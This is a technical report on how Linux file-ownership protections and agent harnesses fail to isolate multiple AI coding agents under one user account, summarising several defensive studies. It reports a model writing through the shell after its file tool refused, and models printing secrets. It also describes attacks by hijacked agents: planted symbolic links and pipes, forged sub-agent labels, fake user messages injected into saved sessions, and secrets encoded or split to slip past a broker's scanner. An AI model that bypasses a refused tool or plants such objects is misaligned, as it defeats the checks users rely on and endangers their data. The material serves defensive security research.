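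In the second row, a lead agent has created the workspace under its own account, which is an easy mistake to make. The kernel then lets every other agent follow the lead agent's links and write to its pipes, because the rules exempt the directory's owner, who can delete or rename anything there anyway. In `/tmp` this exemption does little harm because the owner is root. If B owned the directory, B would get the same protection from A's objects as in the first row and could also delete them.

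The rules prevent the disclosure or overwriting, but A can still delay B's work. After a refusal, B cannot save its report under the agreed name until someone removes A's object.

### What the rules miss

The pipe and file rules apply only when a program opens an existing object with `O_CREAT`, which ordinary reads omit. B can therefore still wait forever when reading a planted pipe, even with `protected_fifos` set to 2. If B reads a planted `AGENTS.md`, the text still enters the model's context. The rules also don't apply to an editing tool that opens only existing files.

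This limit was deliberate. Solar Designer, who wrote the original pipe rule for the security project Openwall, explains in *symlink/hardlink/FIFO restrictions* (2017) that it was meant to catch programs trying to create a regular file. A program that leaves out `O_CREAT` is meant to open something that already exists. Openwall's notes on what its patches broke listed nothing for the pipe rule, and Solar Designer thinks this may be because of its narrow scope.

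Some versions of the Bash shell bypass the protection. *Fix open(O_CREAT) on an extant AFS file in a sticky dir* (Howells, 2025) describes a workaround that Bash's developers added in 1992 for a bug in AFS, a network file system. When the kernel refuses an open with `O_CREAT`, Bash built with this workaround retries without that flag. The rule doesn't apply to the second attempt, so a command such as `echo text >> report.md` can still write to A's file.

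Ramey (2026), who maintains Bash, says in a later exchange about the patch that version 5.3 no longer has the workaround. However, some Linux distributions still ship version 4.2. This matters for agents because they often save text through the shell.

The symbolic link rule has a different gap, because it checks only the last name in a path. Suppose B saves `drafts/plan.md` in the directory from the table's first row. The kernel refuses to follow `plan.md` if it is A's link in a sticky, world-writable directory, but if `drafts` is A's link, the kernel follows it to whatever directory A chose.

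Solar Designer confirmed this gap by testing it in `/tmp` but considered it acceptable, because the attacker could instead create a real `drafts` directory without the sticky bit and plant links inside it, which the rule would not cover either. In the same discussion, Cook (2017) agreed that protecting that case would require very different rules.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Planting a link to a directory is still easier for A, because in a real directory A has to guess each filename and plant a separate link for it.

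The link rule also has no value 2. A team might well keep outsiders out by using a directory that only its own group can write to. The pipe and file rules can apply there, but the kernel follows any member's symbolic links. Openwall's original pipe rule was broader than Linux's value 1 because it covered every sticky directory, regardless of who else could write there.

On network file systems, the kernel's ownership checks may be unreliable because a file's owner number may come from another organisation's server and have no connection with local UIDs (Howells, 2026, *Fix miscomparison of foreign user IDs in the VFS*). On AFS, this can make the kernel refuse a save that it should allow. The numbers can also match by accident, and the kernel could then treat a stranger's object as the user's own. In July 2026, Howells proposed letting each file system do its own ownership checks.

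### Root is restricted too

Root can normally ignore file permissions, but three of the four rules apply to it too. The kernel stops root from following A's link in `/tmp`. According to a comment in the source code, this is deliberate, because attackers often plant links for privileged programs. The pipe and file rules also make no exception for root.

Only the hard link rule exempts root, so a harness running as root can fail to overwrite a file that an ordinary agent owns, even though it could delete the same file.

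### From Openwall to Linux 4.19

Discussion of the link rules dates back to August 1996, according to the 2012 kernel change that added them to Linux. The Openwall and grsecurity security patches offered such rules for years before Linux adopted them. Solar Designer compared the three versions in 2017 and found that Linux's symbolic link rule covered fewer cases than the other two.

In the text for the 2012 change, Cook answers several objections, including that programs should protect themselves by creating files with `O_EXCL`, which makes the open fail if the name already exists. Cook agreed, but said programmers kept making the mistake in new software, while a kernel rule could stop the whole class of attack. `O_EXCL` also works only for new files, so it doesn't suit a plan file that agents keep updating.

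Another objection was that the change might break unknown programs. Cook replied that such programs would be easy to find and fix, unlike programs vulnerable to link attacks. Ubuntu had already used the hard link rule for a year and a half without much disruption.

Linux 3.6 turned both link rules on by default, but the hard link rule soon broke a program called AFD. On 26 October, Torvalds (2012), in *Enabling hardlink restrictions to the Linux VFS in 3.6 by default*, turned both rules off by default because the kernel must not break programs that people use, and left it to distributions to enable them. A week later, Hutchings (2012) wrote a patch that turned them back on for Debian.

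Openwall's pipe rule took longer to reach Linux. *Protected FIFOs and regular files* (Mesoraca, 2017) proposed a version of it and a matching rule for regular files. Solar Designer had noted that attackers could use regular files in much the same way, although pipes made the attacks simpler and more reliable because attackers didn't have to win a race. Linux 4.19 added both rules in 2018.

Mesoraca (2018), in *namei*, lists eight older flaws that the new rules could have prevented. Three of them show the pattern:

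- **CVE-2007-3852:** a startup script for sysstat, a set of monitoring tools, used a fixed filename in `/tmp`.
- **CVE-2011-4834:** a configuration tool for HP's Application Lifecycle Management software also used a fixed name in `/tmp`, where an attacker could plant a pipe or link.
- **CVE-2015-7442:** an IBM installation script used a name in `/tmp` that an attacker could predict from process numbers.

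In each case the attacker could predict the name, as an agent can when a team agrees where to save its results. Mesoraca thinks there were many more such flaws, but that people reporting them often did not mention pipes or regular files. Attackers preferred links until Linux restricted them.

A later bug report to Gentoo (2022), a Linux distribution, cites a flaw in KCron, a program for scheduling tasks, as evidence that `protected_regular` matters in practice. KCron reused a temporary filename in `/tmp` during an editing session, so another user could learn the name and be ready for the next save.

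### Default values

The kernel sets all four settings to 0 by default. On most Linux systems, systemd (the program that starts and manages other services) or the distribution then sets their values.

| Source of the values | Symbolic links | Hard links | Pipes | Regular files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| systemd 259 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debian 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

systemd's values are in *50-default.conf*. Werkmeister (2019) records in *Enable regular file and FIFO protection* that systemd's developers turned on the pipe and file rules in version 241, and warns that the change could break existing software.

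Distributions can override these values. Debian enables the link rules through its own kernel patch, according to *Kernel parameters protecting fifos and regular files* (2020). At the time, Debian's developers were discussing whether to set `protected_fifos` and `protected_regular` to 1, but Debian 11 set `protected_regular` to 2. In 2024, Hutchings proposed a new Debian package containing systemd's values, so other Debian versions may differ from the table.

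Ubuntu removed the pipe and file settings from its copy of systemd in 2019 because it held that its kernel should set them. Reczey warned in *Drop setting fs.protected_regular and fs.protected_fifos from sysctl defaults shipped by systemd* that this would leave Ubuntu less secure than other distributions until the kernel did so. Ubuntu's current documentation describes both settings but does not give their values. Gentoo extended its kernel patch to cover pipes and regular files in March 2022, mainly for users without systemd. Red Hat has also begun enabling `protected_regular`, according to a message in the discussion of *Fix open(O_CREAT) on an extant AFS file in a sticky dir*.

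The stricter settings can confuse people who share files legitimately. Feuchtinger (2021), in *default kernel setting protected_regular=2 breaks file system access*, complained that Debian 11 refused writes that the file's permissions clearly allowed, and described a user checking permissions, logs and release notes without finding an explanation. Another participant defended the default, arguing that anyone who wants an insecure configuration should have to choose it explicitly.

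An agent could also fail to identify the cause of the error and try another command. If that command opens the file without `O_CREAT`, the write succeeds.

Checking the settings on each machine is safer than assuming them from the distribution. A small virtual machine that starts without systemd may still have the kernel's default of 0 (off) for all four rules, even if the host has them on. The four files in `/proc/sys/fs/` show the current values. Only root could read these files when Linux introduced the rules, but current kernels let any user read them, so a harness can check them at startup without special rights.

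## Why do those rules often fail to protect agents from each other?

The rules often fail because the kernel compares user IDs to determine whether an object belongs to another user, and agents started by one person usually share that person's ID. The kernel therefore treats anything one agent plants as if it belonged to the next agent.

### Every ownership test passes

Suppose the researcher and the writer both run as UID 1000. Their workspace is sticky, world-writable and owned by root, and all four settings are on, so it is as well protected as the Linux rules allow.

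| Action | What the kernel checks | Result under one UID |
|---|---|---|
| The writer opens the researcher's symbolic link | Whether the process owns the link | The kernel follows it |
| The writer saves to the researcher's pipe | Whether the process owns the pipe | The kernel opens it |
| The writer saves to the researcher's regular file | Whether the process owns the file | The kernel opens it |
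| The researcher makes a hard link to the writer's file | Whether the process owns the file | The kernel makes the link |
| The researcher deletes the writer's file | Whether the process owns the file or the directory | The kernel deletes it |

If agents A, B and C in the earlier example had shared one UID, every refusal in that table would have become a success.

The researcher can hard-link even a file that the writer has made private, because the Linux kernel applies the hard link rule only when the process's UID differs from the file owner's.

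Ordinary permissions fail in the same way. The writer can make `findings.md` private or read-only, but the researcher also counts as the file's owner, so it can change those permissions.

Agents share a user ID (UID) because a Linux process passes its UID to every process it starts. Switching to another UID normally takes administrator rights, so a harness started by an ordinary user cannot simply give each agent its own account. Several agents may also run inside one process, with the harness making all their file requests. The kernel then cannot identify which agent a request came from.

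### Most project directories are not sticky

Separate user IDs would not be enough to make the rules for symbolic links, pipes and regular files take effect, because those rules apply only in sticky directories. Neither `mkdir` nor `git clone` sets the sticky bit. `/tmp` has it because the operating system sets it there.

Usually, only the owner of a new project directory can write to it. An administrator who moves each agent to its own account must therefore give the other accounts write access. If the administrator does this but forgets to set the sticky bit, only the hard link rule still helps.

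### What harnesses check instead

A harness can identify which agent made each tool call, so it could enforce the separation that the kernel cannot. Li and colleagues found little evidence that harnesses do this in their October 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems. Files had the most gaps of the 19 areas they covered, with 9 of 12 mechanisms missing. For example, agents had neither their own file permissions nor a restricted view of the file system.

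The researchers also ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container without internet access, and all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, to test whether the harness would block an action if a model attempted it. In the other runs, the model chose its own actions, usually with five runs per test. The researchers judged the results by checking the state of the container because a tool's own messages could be wrong, as when one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

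The first experiment tested writes outside the workspace. In bypass mode, which turns off approval prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused such writes, including those through a symbolic link. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed them. In all three products, a shell command could make the same write. When the model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

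The shell result applies to bypass mode. In the two stricter modes, Codex CLI's kernel-enforced sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both still worked. But even a check that no command could avoid would not protect agents in a shared workspace from each other, because it restricts access to files outside the workspace, not to another agent's files inside it.

Another experiment changed a file after an agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. In scripted runs, the file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer version with text based on the old one. Claude Code's file tool blocked the write, but a shell command overwrote the newer version in all three products.

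An agent that saves an outdated copy of a file could undo a security repair. For example, if a reviewer deletes a hostile line from `tasks.md` while another agent is still working from an older copy, the line returns when that agent saves its copy.

The model kept the newer edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by reading the file again or only adding text at the end. Another 12 runs were inconclusive because the write did not finish. Accidental overwrites may therefore be rare, but the two file tools would not stop a hijacked agent from overwriting a newer version on purpose.

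In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when the agent that started it could. Giving a sub-agent the risky job of reading web pages therefore does not by itself limit what it can write if a page hijacks it. Claude Code's documentation describes separate permissions for sub-agents, but someone has to configure them.

The harnesses label each sub-agent's report with its sender, which could partly make up for the missing user ID. In one experiment, a sub-agent wrote a false label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that kept the label from passing as genuine, but in Codex CLI the false label looked the same as a genuine one. The experiment did not test whether the model treated it as genuine.

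### What agents share outside the workspace

Agents under one account also share the user's other files and processes. Li and colleagues found that a process could read the environment variables of another process under the same UID in all three products. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the value in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, it hid the value every time. No product's harness prevented the read, so the secret's safety depended on whether the model printed it.

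Agents working in separate project directories can also influence each other through a memory file in the user's home directory. All three products loaded a note from this file into sessions on every project, and the model received it as instructions. Deleting the note still left its text in the saved record of the earlier session.

When the researchers added a false entry in the correct format to those saved records and resumed the session, all three products presented it to the model as a message from the user. This happened in all 24 runs. An agent running under the same account could add such an entry to another agent's session unless a sandbox or a permission rule protected the file.

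These experiments covered one version of each of three products, with one model and no human user present. The researchers chose which mechanisms to test instead of sampling them, and 84 of their 116 verdicts on operating system mechanisms rest only on their analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms and found that two they had earlier judged missing existed in a weak form. Their total of 65 missing mechanisms is therefore less certain than the individual test results. None of the experiments had one agent plant a link or pipe for another.

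### When one assistant serves several people

A shared user ID causes a similar problem when several people use the same assistant. The kernel knows only the assistant's UID, so it cannot keep one person's files from another. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested this in May 2026 on four open-source assistants:

- OpenClaw, with its default settings and therefore no sandbox.
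- IronClaw, a security-focused alternative that runs many of its tools in a sandbox.
- Nanobot, a deliberately small assistant. The researchers turned on its optional sandbox.
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container.

The attacker was either another person messaging the assistant or someone who had written a malicious skill, an add-on made of instructions and sometimes programs. The researchers ran each assistant in a virtual machine, monitored it from the kernel, and restored it to a clean state before every test. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in up to three attempts.

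The table covers the attacks most relevant to files and to separation between users. "n/a" means the attack did not apply to that assistant.

| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's secret | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Change another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Read another skill's private file | Succeeded | n/a | Succeeded | Succeeded |
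| Overwrite the assistant's memory | Succeeded | n/a | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Read a secret in the home folder | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Change the assistant's settings | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Overwrite the assistant's program code | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The sandboxes protected the host better than they protected the assistant's users from one another. For example, NemoClaw's container kept an attacker away from the secret in the home folder, but both users' conversations were inside the container, so the attacker could read the other user's secret just by asking the assistant for it. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate session store and a separate workspace for tools.

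The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, a model with public weights. Stronger models refused more often, but not consistently. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw returned only a redacted version of the other user's secret, while OpenClaw still disclosed it in full. Newer versions of the models and assistants may behave differently. The table also does not show how often each attack works, because the bar for success was low.

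### Where else the check can be made

Other layers can enforce a boundary that one shared account cannot. The table applies when each layer is otherwise set up in the usual way.

| Where the check is made | Whose user ID applies | Whether the four Linux settings apply |
|---|---|---|
| File tool in the harness | The user who started the harness | Yes on Linux, but the agents' objects all have one owner |
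| Landlock sandbox on Linux | The same user, although Landlock's own rules ignore it | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Seatbelt sandbox on macOS | The same user | No, because macOS does not have them |
| Containers that share a volume | The account in each container, after any translation | Yes, with the host's values |
| gVisor | The container's account inside, gVisor's own process on the host | Unclear inside the sandbox |
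| Virtual machine with a host folder | A guest account inside, a host account outside | Each Linux kernel applies its own values |
| Remote tool server | The server's account | Only if the server keeps ordinary files on Linux |

### Landlock and Seatbelt

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files, and Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. Neither gives agents separate user IDs, so two agents allowed to write to the workspace can still change each other's files.

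Landlock avoids one weakness of the path checks described earlier because it ties each rule to an inode instead of a name, as shown in the source code of the Linux kernel's *Landlock LSM*. When a sandboxed process opens a file, Landlock starts from the file the kernel has reached and checks for rules that cover it or a directory above it. If the researcher plants a link to a private file outside the workspace, a writer confined to the workspace cannot open that file through the link, but a harness running outside the sandbox still can.

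Landlock also checks hard links, regardless of who owns the file. It blocks a process from linking or moving a file into a directory where the process would have more rights to that file. For example, if the researcher may only read the user's notes, it cannot give a note a second name in the workspace and then edit the note through that name.

However, this test checks only the process that makes the link. If the researcher has full access to both the notes and the workspace, and its rules allow links between them, it can make a hard link in the workspace to a private note. A writer confined to the workspace can then read the note through that link.

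A Landlock rule can let an agent create regular files in the workspace but not symbolic links or named pipes. This prevents agents from planting links and pipes, even when they share one UID. It also stops some ordinary tools from working, such as the package manager npm, which creates symbolic links for the commands it installs.

### Containers

Separate containers can still run under the same user ID. Docker runs programs as root unless the image or the user specifies another account, and two containers from the same image normally use the same user ID. If both run as UID 1000 and share a volume, the kernel treats each as the owner of the other's files there.

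Linux can map a container's user IDs to different IDs on the host. If the administrator gives each container a different range of host IDs, the ownership rules can distinguish two containers even when both use UID 1000 internally. Most of the rules also require the shared directory to be sticky.

### gVisor

gVisor is a sandbox that handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. This creates two places where an ownership check could happen: inside gVisor and on the host.

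It is unclear whether gVisor applies equivalents of the four Linux rules inside the sandbox. In a version from December 2022, the functions in gVisor's *vfs.go* that open files and create hard links do not compare owners. They pass the caller's identity to separate code for each type of file system, so any such rule would have to be there. An operator who relies on these rules should test them inside the sandbox with two accounts, as Cook did for Linux in 2018.

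On the host, a helper process called the gofer can open files for the sandbox. According to gVisor's *gofer.go*, the gofer holds `CAP_FOWNER`, which exempts it from the sticky bit's limits and the hard link rule, and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets it ignore ordinary file permissions. The host's kernel therefore will not reliably stop the gofer from doing something one agent should not be able to do to another, so gVisor has to check each request first.

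gVisor also has a mode called directfs, in which the sandbox opens files itself instead of asking the gofer each time. gVisor (2023) explains that the sandbox receives file descriptors for the directories it may use and cannot reach the rest of the host's file system. This limits where a planted link can lead, but the shared workspace is one of those directories.

According to gVisor's documentation, gVisor by default treats folders mounted from the host as shared and checks them for changes made outside the sandbox. This lets one agent notice another's new files, but gVisor does not check whether they are safe to open. gVisor's *package fsgofer* describes a separate option that controls whether the gofer may connect to named pipes on the host. Leaving it off prevents a process outside the sandbox from using such a pipe to exchange text with an agent inside.

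### Virtual machines and remote tools

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent with administrator rights inside it can turn off the guest's four settings without affecting the host's. But the virtual machine does not protect a host folder that the user has mounted in it. If that folder is the user's whole home directory, an agent may be able to read private files there without planting anything.

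Sharing a smaller folder is safer, but programs on the host may still open what the agent leaves in it. As with containers, a link that is broken for the agent may resolve to a real file on the host.

The host's ownership rules may not help, because the service that shares the folder often creates the guest's files under the host user's own account. A link made by the guest then appears to belong to the user whose program opens it.

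A remote tool server usually uses one account to store files for all its agents, which may run on different machines. Its kernel therefore treats them as the same user, even if each runs under a different UID on its own machine. The server has to identify each agent from its login or access token and decide which files that agent may use. If it keeps the data in a database instead of ordinary files, agents cannot plant links or pipes there, but they can still leave hostile text.

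## How well do stronger defences work when tested?

Two research systems from 2026 stopped or reversed most of the harm in their own tests. Zero-Trust Agent Cells let only 2 of 74 attacks succeed, although it stopped 14 of the others by waiting for a person's approval. YoloFS lets an agent change files but keeps every change reversible until the user accepts it. Neither evaluation included a named pipe or a directory that two agents could both write to.

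### Binding a decision to an object

Daniel Commey's *Names Are Not Objects* traces many attacks on coding agents to one mistake, in which a check approves a name and a later step turns that name into something else. Under Commey's rule, a system must authorise the object it will use, and then use only that object. An object can be a particular file, a program with all its arguments, or a network address.

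Zero-Trust Agent Cells applies this rule assuming that an attacker already controls the model, the harness and any code the agent runs. Each agent runs in a cell, a sandbox that prevents it from opening workspace files, using the network or starting other programs. The agent can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that decides whether to carry them out.

Suppose an agent asks to read `config.txt`, which an attacker has planted as a link to `.env`, a file of passwords in the same workspace.

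1. The broker checks the request's digital signature. Each cell has its own secret key, so the broker can tell agents apart even if they share a user ID.
2. It resolves the path, finds that `config.txt` leads to `.env`, and records that file's inode number. If the link led outside the workspace, the broker would refuse the request here.
3. It looks up `.env`, not `config.txt`, in its rules. The 26 default rules require approval for likely passwords and keys, and for writing files that other tools run or obey. Reading a file with more than one hard link also needs approval, because the broker does not know the file's other names.
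4. It holds the request and shows a reviewer that the agent wants to read `.env`. An approval expires after ten minutes and works once, for this agent, this request and this file.
5. The agent sends the request again with the approval. The broker resolves the path afresh, opens one directory at a time without following links, and refuses if it reaches a different inode.
6. It records the result in a signed log. It also makes an entry before acting, and does not act if it cannot write that entry.

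When an agent saves a file, the broker writes a temporary file and moves it over the requested name. The move replaces any link planted there at the last moment instead of following it.

Agents can also ask the broker to run programs such as Git and Python. The broker builds a sandbox for each program from the same rules. The program cannot use the network or start other processes, so an attacker cannot use Git's clean filters to run a command. A running program cannot request approval, so its sandbox blocks anything the broker would have held for review.

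### The 74 attacks

Commey scripted the attacks, so the results show how well each defence contains a hijacked agent, not how easily an agent can be hijacked. After each attack, a checker looked for a real effect, such as a marked secret in a reply or a changed file outside the workspace. All 74 attacks succeeded without any defence in place.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each defence. "Held" means that the request was waiting for a reviewer, who did not respond.

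| Type of attack | Total | Tool allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Zero-Trust Agent Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0, with 5 held |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0, with 2 held |
| Handoff to other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0, with 5 held |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2, with 1 held |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
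| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, with 1 held |
| All | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2, with 14 held |

The allowlist permitted only certain commands and network hosts and rejected absolute paths and paths containing `..`. The command sandbox also stopped programs from writing outside the workspace or using the network, but let them read anything and did not confine the harness.

Seven file system attacks got past the command sandbox. Zero-Trust Agent Cells blocked the three that used symbolic links to reach files outside the workspace and held the other four for review. Those four read `.env` directly or under another name.

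All eight handoff attacks beat the simpler defences because a tool later ran the planted file, or would have acted on it, outside the sandbox. Zero-Trust Agent Cells blocked the three attacks in which a Python script wrote the file. It held the other five, in which the agent asked the broker to write it.

The two successful attacks sent a secret key to a network address that the rules allowed. One encoded the key and the other split it between two messages, so the broker's scan for secrets did not detect it.

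The system blocked 58 attacks outright and held 14 for a reviewer's approval. The 14 are a weaker result, because 13 of them succeeded when Commey removed the approval step. Stopping them therefore depends on a reviewer reading the prompt and refusing. The prompt shows the file's real destination, unlike the prompts in GhostApproval, but Commey did not study how well people judge such prompts or whether they tire of them.

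### Replays, races and another agent's files

Ten of the attacks recreate published ones, including GhostApproval, GitSpawn and the replaced Python interpreter in Cursor. The allowlist stopped none of them, and the command sandbox stopped four. Zero-Trust Agent Cells blocked seven and held three: an editor task, an agent hook and a file that makes Git treat a directory as a repository. Commey reproduced how each attack worked but did not run the affected products.

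Separate trials tested the check-to-use race in which a background process replaces a workspace directory with a link during a read. The attack succeeded in all 10 trials with no defence and in none of 10 against the full system. The system protects against it in two ways. The broker opens one directory at a time, and programs cannot leave background processes running. The attack still failed every time when either protection was removed, but succeeded in all 10 trials when both were removed.

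The test also included a second agent with its own workspace and a private file. Three attacks tried to read from that workspace: through an absolute path, through Git, and directly from the first agent's process. Zero-Trust Agent Cells blocked all three, while the simpler defences missed the direct read. Zero-Trust Agent Cells also stopped one agent from impersonating the other or using the other's approval. However, the test included no attack that wrote to the other agent's workspace or left anything there for that agent to open.

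None of the 74 attacks used a named pipe. The design should prevent a planted pipe from capturing a saved file, because the broker saves by moving a new file into the pipe's place. A hijacked agent would also struggle to send false text through a pipe, because it cannot leave a program running at the other end.

A pipe might still stall the broker when an agent asks to read it. Commey does not describe checking for pipes before a read or opening files without waiting. The broker handles one request at a time, so a stall would hold up every agent that uses it. Commey excludes attacks that only stop the broker from working.

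### What the protection costs

Zero-Trust Agent Cells completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 approval prompts. The three that failed were starting another program from Python, creating a virtual environment and reading `.env` from a Python script. The simpler defences completed all 46 operations without prompts.

The system also completed only four of seven longer workflows. One failed because its build had to start another program, as many real builds do. Another failed because it needed a virtual environment. The third used `git commit -a`, which commits whatever the edited files contain when the command runs. The system refuses that command because an agent could change the files after a reviewer had approved the commit.

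Speed is a smaller problem. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, about nine-tenths of it for authentication, and the tested programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the system than without it. A model usually takes much longer than that to write its next tool call. However, one broker handled only about 300 small file reads per second, so agents in a large team could have to wait.

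### How far the results carry over

The evidence comes from one macOS prototype and one small Python project. The command sandbox in the comparison imitates deployed products, and Commey has not connected the system to an ordinary coding agent. A Linux version would need a new way to protect individual files, because Landlock cannot exclude a file from a directory it otherwise allows.

Commey wrote both the defence and the suite of attacks used to test it, so the suite may miss attacks that Commey did not think of. Building the suite and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in the defence. In one, an agent could get approval to read a harmless certificate through a link, point the link at `.env`, and then use the approval to read the passwords there. Commey fixed all eight, but says that extending the suite kept revealing new aliases.

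The handoff rules cover only the tools that Commey knew about. Such rules can't establish whether an agent's edit to a build file or test is safe, because agents have to edit those files. None of the attacks planted hostile instructions for another model to follow, for example in `AGENTS.md`. The broker could correctly identify that file and still deliver the attacker's instructions.

The largest gap for agent teams is that each agent had its own workspace in the tests. When the broker saves a file, it checks the old file, then replaces it in a separate step. This is safe only if nothing else changes the workspace between the two steps, and Commey acknowledges that a program outside the system, such as the developer's editor, could do so. A single broker might keep a shared directory protected by handling requests one at a time, but two brokers would not, because one could change the directory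 between the other's check and replacement.

### 290 reports of misused files

YoloFS starts from a different problem, the damage that agents often do to files by mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

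Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% overwrote or corrupted files, 39% deleted them and 17% leaked secrets. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The model took a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports, while prompt injection played a part in only 21. These counts support designing for accidents, but they do not show that attacks are rare, because people are more likely to notice and report a deleted project than a stolen password. Public reports also cannot show how often agents cause harm overall.

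### How YoloFS makes changes reversible

YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits on top of the computer's ordinary one. It uses staging, snapshots and what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission.

With staging, YoloFS stores an agent's changes separately from the original files. The agent sees the changed versions, while programs outside its session still see the originals. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the original files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

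YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS checks permission before it allows access. A rule can allow or deny access to a path, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask the user. In that last case, the program pauses until the user answers, and the user can save the answer as a rule. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, the permission check comes before staging.

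Zhong and colleagues note in their April preprint that an agent usually has the same credentials as its user. YoloFS therefore recognises an agent's processes by the root directory they run under. This check prevents an agent from approving its own requests, but it does not distinguish between agents in the same session.

### Tests with a working agent

Zhong and colleagues first gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged a small project. One command was supposed to format code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other.

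With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11 tasks. Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for example when a setup script replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file. The user could still discard those changes, but would have to notice them first. An attacker would probably choose changes that fit the task, as these did.

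The second test used 112 simple file operations, some of them outside the project or through symbolic links. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex did as well without YoloFS, succeeding in 100% of tasks with an average of 0.4 prompts. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may detect more of the hidden damage.

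YoloFS reads and writes files at almost the normal speed. In a test on the Linux kernel's code, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

### Which planted objects would staging stop?

Zhong and colleagues did not test YoloFS against objects planted to deceive another agent. The table's entries are inferred from the design, assuming that YoloFS allows access inside the project and asks before allowing access to files outside it.

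| Planted object | Effect of staging | Effect of permission rules |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link to a private file | Cannot undo a read | Ask before the read |
| Symbolic link to a startup file | Holds the write for review | Ask before the write |
| Hard link to a private file | Sends writes to a copy, cannot undo a read | May miss it, because they go by path |
| Named pipe in the project | Cannot undo a stall or recover captured text | Allow it |
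| Settings file that a tool obeys | Hides it from tools outside the session until commit | Allow it |
| Text that another agent obeys | Hides it from other sessions until commit | Allow it |

The results for symbolic links in the 112 tasks support the first two rows. Tasks inside the project needed no prompts, while those that used a link to something outside it needed an average of 0.8 prompts. YoloFS therefore appears to check where a link leads. The rows on hard links and pipes are less certain because Zhong and colleagues do not explain how YoloFS stages either.

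Staging protects agents from each other best when each has its own session. Zhong and colleagues say that agents working at the same time then get isolated views of a shared workspace. If a hijacked researcher agent plants a link, the writer agent cannot see it until the user commits the researcher's changes. Legitimate findings are also hidden until then, so the user has to review every handoff. If both agents work in one session, the writer immediately sees both the findings and the planted link.

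The commit is the weak point, because a user may accept one bad file in a long list of changes. *Aegis OS* (November 2026) tests this with another system that stages each agent's changes. In 10 of its 80 attacks, an agent that already had an hour-long permission to commit tried to add files that tools run automatically. Another 10 tried to cross the boundary between customers. For comparison, an unconfined program with access to the customers' shared storage read all 10 confidential files. None of the 80 attacks succeeded against Aegis OS. A strict alternative that broke software installation still let 48 through, partly because agents could overwrite one another's work.

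*Sandlock* (2026) offers a similar choice to commit or discard changes on Linux. Neither of its two methods needs administrator rights, while YoloFS needs its own file system in the kernel.

### Preventing harm or undoing it

Zero-Trust Agent Cells tries to prevent harmful actions, while YoloFS mostly lets the agent act and stages its changes so that they can be undone. Only prevention can protect against effects that leave the file system, such as a secret sent over the network, but it also stops legitimate work, as in the three failed workflows. Staging lets most work continue and can catch damage that no rule covers, if somebody notices it before the commit.

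The results do not show which system is safer, because Commey used scripts that attacked on purpose, while Zhong and colleagues used a working agent that ran into hidden accidents. The designs could be combined, using object checks for reads and network access, and staging for writes, but neither Commey nor Zhong and colleagues tested this.

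## How should a directory shared by several agents be set up?

Each agent should have its own user account and be able to write only to its own directories, and a separate program should copy finished files to the other agents. The agents then never have to open a link or pipe that another agent created. The copied files can still contain text written to mislead the next agent, which requires a further rule.

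No published test appears to cover this whole arrangement. Experiments or past flaws support some parts of it, but the only support for others is how Linux works.

### The layout

Suppose agents A, B and C run on one Linux machine under UIDs 1001, 1002 and 1003. A fourth account, UID 1010, runs the publisher, a small program that copies finished files. The three agents belong to a group called `team`. An administrator has to create the accounts and set up a system service that starts each agent under its own account.

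In a mode such as 0750, the last three digits give the rights of the owner, the group and everyone else. For a directory, 7 allows reading, writing and passing through, 5 allows everything except writing, and 0 allows nothing.

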